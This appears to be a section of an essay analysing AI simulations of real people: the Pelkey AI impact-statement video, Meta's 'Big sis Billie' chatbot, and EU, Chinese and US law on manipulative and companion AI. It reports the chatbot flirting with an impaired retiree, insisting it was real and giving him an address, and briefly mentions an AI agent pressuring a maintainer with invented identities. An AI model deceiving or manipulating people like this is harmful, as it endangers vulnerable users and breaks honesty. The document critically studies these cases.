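NPR's *Family shows AI video of slain victim as an impact statement* (2025) explains how the family made the video. For two years, Wales had kept a list of what she would say, but she got stuck when she sat down to write her statement. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, but she was sure her brother would have, and she wrote a script from his point of view. Her husband and a business partner then produced the video in a few days, using several AI tools, a clip of about four and a half minutes and the photograph from Pelkey's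 funeral. The figure in the video introduced itself as a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness.

The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, even though prosecutors had asked for nine and the video's message was one of forgiveness. The video may have led to a longer sentence by making Pelkey more sympathetic and his death seem worse. Or it may have made no difference, since ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* describes 10.5 years as the presumptive term, the one a judge starts from.

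On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that the three judges wrote that the family had created Pelkey's thoughts "from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges accepted the real footage of him but found the generated statements too unreliable for a judge to use. According to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), the court had no doubt that the video affected the length of the sentence. Prosecutors had argued that Lang did not take it into account, and they are appealing to the state's Supreme Court. The family's lawyers say Lang had heard from nine relatives and friends before the video began.

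Kristen Reller, who represented Horcasitas in the appeal, argued that the video gave the words an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud. A direct test of simulated people would need a similar comparison, in which different speakers make the same request. But a court cannot repeat the sentencing with Wales reading the script herself, so its ruling on fairness does not measure how much difference the simulation made.

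Lang told the family that they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it", so he seems to have understood that the words were theirs. But he also called the video genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". This is some evidence that people can attribute the real person's feelings to an obvious copy, though Lang was also being kind to a grieving family. In 2025 Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts, told NPR that the video had a more limited impact because its audience was a judge, not a jury, but that view looks too optimistic after the appeal.

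The case still differs from Ruth's in several ways. The video could not react to anyone, so it was not fully a simulated person, and Lang had no attachment to Pelkey. Wales was open about wanting to move the court. When she heard that the judges had found the video too emotional, she told KJZZ, "That was the point". If the video harmed anyone, it harmed Horcasitas, who could not question Pelkey about the script because Pelkey was dead and his sister had written it.

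### "Big sis Billie"

In 2023, Meta released a chatbot called Billie, an older-sister character with the face of Kendall Jenner, a model and reality television star. Meta deleted the character less than a year later but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger. The variant had the same opening line and a picture of another dark-haired woman.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the chatbot's exchanges with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef known as Bue. A stroke in 2017 had affected his concentration, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood in New Jersey. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot flirted with him, said its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love, and suggested meeting. Bue asked several times whether it was real. It assured him that it was, and gave him an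 address and a door code in New York.

On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going and his son called the police, but he set off for the station that evening. He fell near a car park on the way and died three days later.

Bue was the recipient and Meta was the operator, but it is less clear whether there was a modelled person. Meta says that Big sis Billie is not Jenner and does not claim to be, and by 2025 the chatbot retained little of her. Bue also had little time to form a bond, since the whole conversation is about a thousand words long. The chatbot's claim to be real swayed him, and his daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home without it.

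Nobody at Meta wanted Bue to take a train to New York. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's policies reflected its emphasis on engagement. Meta's internal standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. Klenk's account of manipulation fits this case better than one that requires a hidden plan, because the program's messages were geared to getting a response from Bue, whether or not he had any reason to give it. His fall was an accident, and a man in his condition might have come to harm some other way, but he fell while hurrying to meet someone who did not exist.

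Two weeks after that article, Reuters reported that Meta's services also hosted flirtatious chatbots with the names and faces of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities, without their permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. Here it was obvious whom the chatbots imitated, and some insisted they were the real celebrity. The report was mainly about consent and sexual content, so it adds little evidence on whether a famous face makes people do things they would otherwise refuse.

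| | Records of a real person | Convincing copy | Bond with the copy | Changed behaviour | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned daughter's voice | Probably | Briefly | No | Yes | $15,000 |
| Jennifer Crecente chatbot | Name and photograph | No | None reported | None reported | Distress to her family |
| Pelkey video | Yes | Yes, but not interactive | No | Disputed | Possibly a longer sentence |
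| Big sis Billie | Hardly any | As a human, not as Jenner | Slight | Yes | Death after a fall |

The middle column is the weakest, because none of these operators had a lasting bond to exploit.

People or companies ran the systems in all four cases. The closest example to an AI operator is an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which an AI agent used invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer, who refused.

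### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system if

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
3. someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made, and
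4. that decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Ruth's company probably meets the first two conditions, since it uses her brother's manner of speaking to hide its commission. The third requires that she would have refused the fund without the manipulation, which is also the hardest thing to prove about the bond. The fourth depends on how much she loses. If the fund wipes out most of her inheritance, the harm is surely significant. If it performs like any other fund and only charges a high fee, the harm may not be significant, even though the company has treated her the same way. A regulator could try adding up small losses across thousands of customers, but a court might not accept this.

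The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative in a scam. The ban therefore covers calls like the one to Brightwell, but it is unlikely to deter criminals who are already committing fraud.

Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the ban will miss most harm from long emotional conversations. The "Danger of Mirrors" in the paper's subtitle is that a chatbot that reflects a user's mood can make a bad mood worse over weeks or months. Krook's main example is a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The Act allows for harm that builds up over time, but it would be difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the man's death because he was already in despair. The company also had nothing to gain from his death, since it wanted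 his attention.

Krook cites a British inquest in which a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. He calls this a precedent for cumulative harm, but it is a weak one, since a coroner does not decide legal liability and the finding does not bind European courts.

He also worries that the ban requires proof of purpose. That worry is partly out of date, because he relies partly on a 2023 draft, and the final Article 5 also covers systems that distort behaviour without aiming to. His objections apply less to Ruth's case, because moving money leaves a record and her company has an obvious purpose. She would still have to show that she would otherwise have kept the money where it was.

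The Act also protects people by requiring providers to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Krook compares this to a magic show, where the audience knows the magician will deceive them and falls for the trick anyway. He adds that labels may even deepen trust. The experience of griefbot users supports the comparison, but it does not show that a label made them trust the program more. The rule does not cover the disclosure Ruth needs about the commission.

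Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. This ban might have protected Bue in Europe. It does not list grief, so Ruth's lawyer would have to argue that bereavement is a social situation. European data protection law does not apply to the dead, so it protects Peter's messages only where they contain information about living people, such as Ruth.

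### China's rules on human-like services

China has written rules specifically for services like Ruth's. On 10 April 2026, five government bodies published measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover AI that simulates a human personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A griefbot fits that description well. The law firm also lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

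Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Article 8 as banning content that encourages self-harm or suicide. Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave. This should restrain companion apps that ignore a goodbye, though a character that promises one more piece of news may not technically be preventing the user from leaving. Article 19 does not protect Ruth when the program recommends the fund, because she is not trying to leave.

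In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describe China's measures as the country's first to treat inducement by human-like AI as the central risk. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued for comment in December 2025 would have barred providers from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions and from simulating the relatives of elderly users.

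Those two draft rules address Ruth's situation more directly than anything in the European Act. The first requires no minimum amount of harm, but someone would have to decide which decisions are unreasonable. The second avoids that problem by removing the copy altogether, but only for the elderly. It would let the company go on simulating Peter if Ruth is 45, and it would take a griefbot away from a contented widow of 80 even if it had never been used to get anything from her.

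The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) make a related criticism of the final measures in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They object that the measures use a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and they propose adding a person's mental state. This would better protect the recently bereaved, but a company can find out whether its customers are in a fragile state only by watching them closely, and it could use the same information to choose when to ask them for money. 董 and 汪 also want clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In Ruth's case, the indirect provider might be the developer of the language model that Peter runs on.

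The measures apply only to services offered to the public. They don't cover a company that secretly simulates a person to test its appeals on the copy, or someone who privately sets up a griefbot to manipulate a relative. A cloned voice used for a single phone call also falls outside them because it provides no ongoing interaction. A separate draft on digital virtual humans, which was open for comment in April 2026, may cover more of the avatars.

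### American laws on replicas and companions

In the United States, much of the relevant law is state law, and some of it protects the people being copied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people rights over their voice and likeness, including AI imitations of them. California has restricted digital replicas of the dead since 2025, but only for people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over a person's voice and visual likeness.

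These laws suit singers and actors. Peter was neither, and Ruth's program copies his writing style, not his looks or voice. Even if the laws covered his texting style, the right to give permission would usually pass to his heirs when he died, and his heir may well be Ruth, who wanted the copy.

Other state laws protect users of companion chatbots. According to Horwitz, New York requires a reminder that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Maine also requires disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

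A reminder probably would not have saved Bue. His chat began with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared under the character's name, but next to its profile picture was a blue tick like the one Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. A rule against chatbots saying they are real when asked would have helped him more than a notice every three hours. Neither rule would help Ruth, who has never asked whether she is talking to a real person.

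The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that automated calls with AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, need the consent of the person called. Fraud was already a crime, but the callers are hard to find.

Ruth's best protection may be financial regulation that is much older than griefbots. An American company that recommends investments for a commission generally has to register as a broker and disclose the conflict of interest, even when the recommendation comes from a simulated brother. But these rules protect her only because the company chose to sell an investment. They would not apply if the program had persuaded her to buy a more expensive subscription or to stop seeing a friend who disliked the program.
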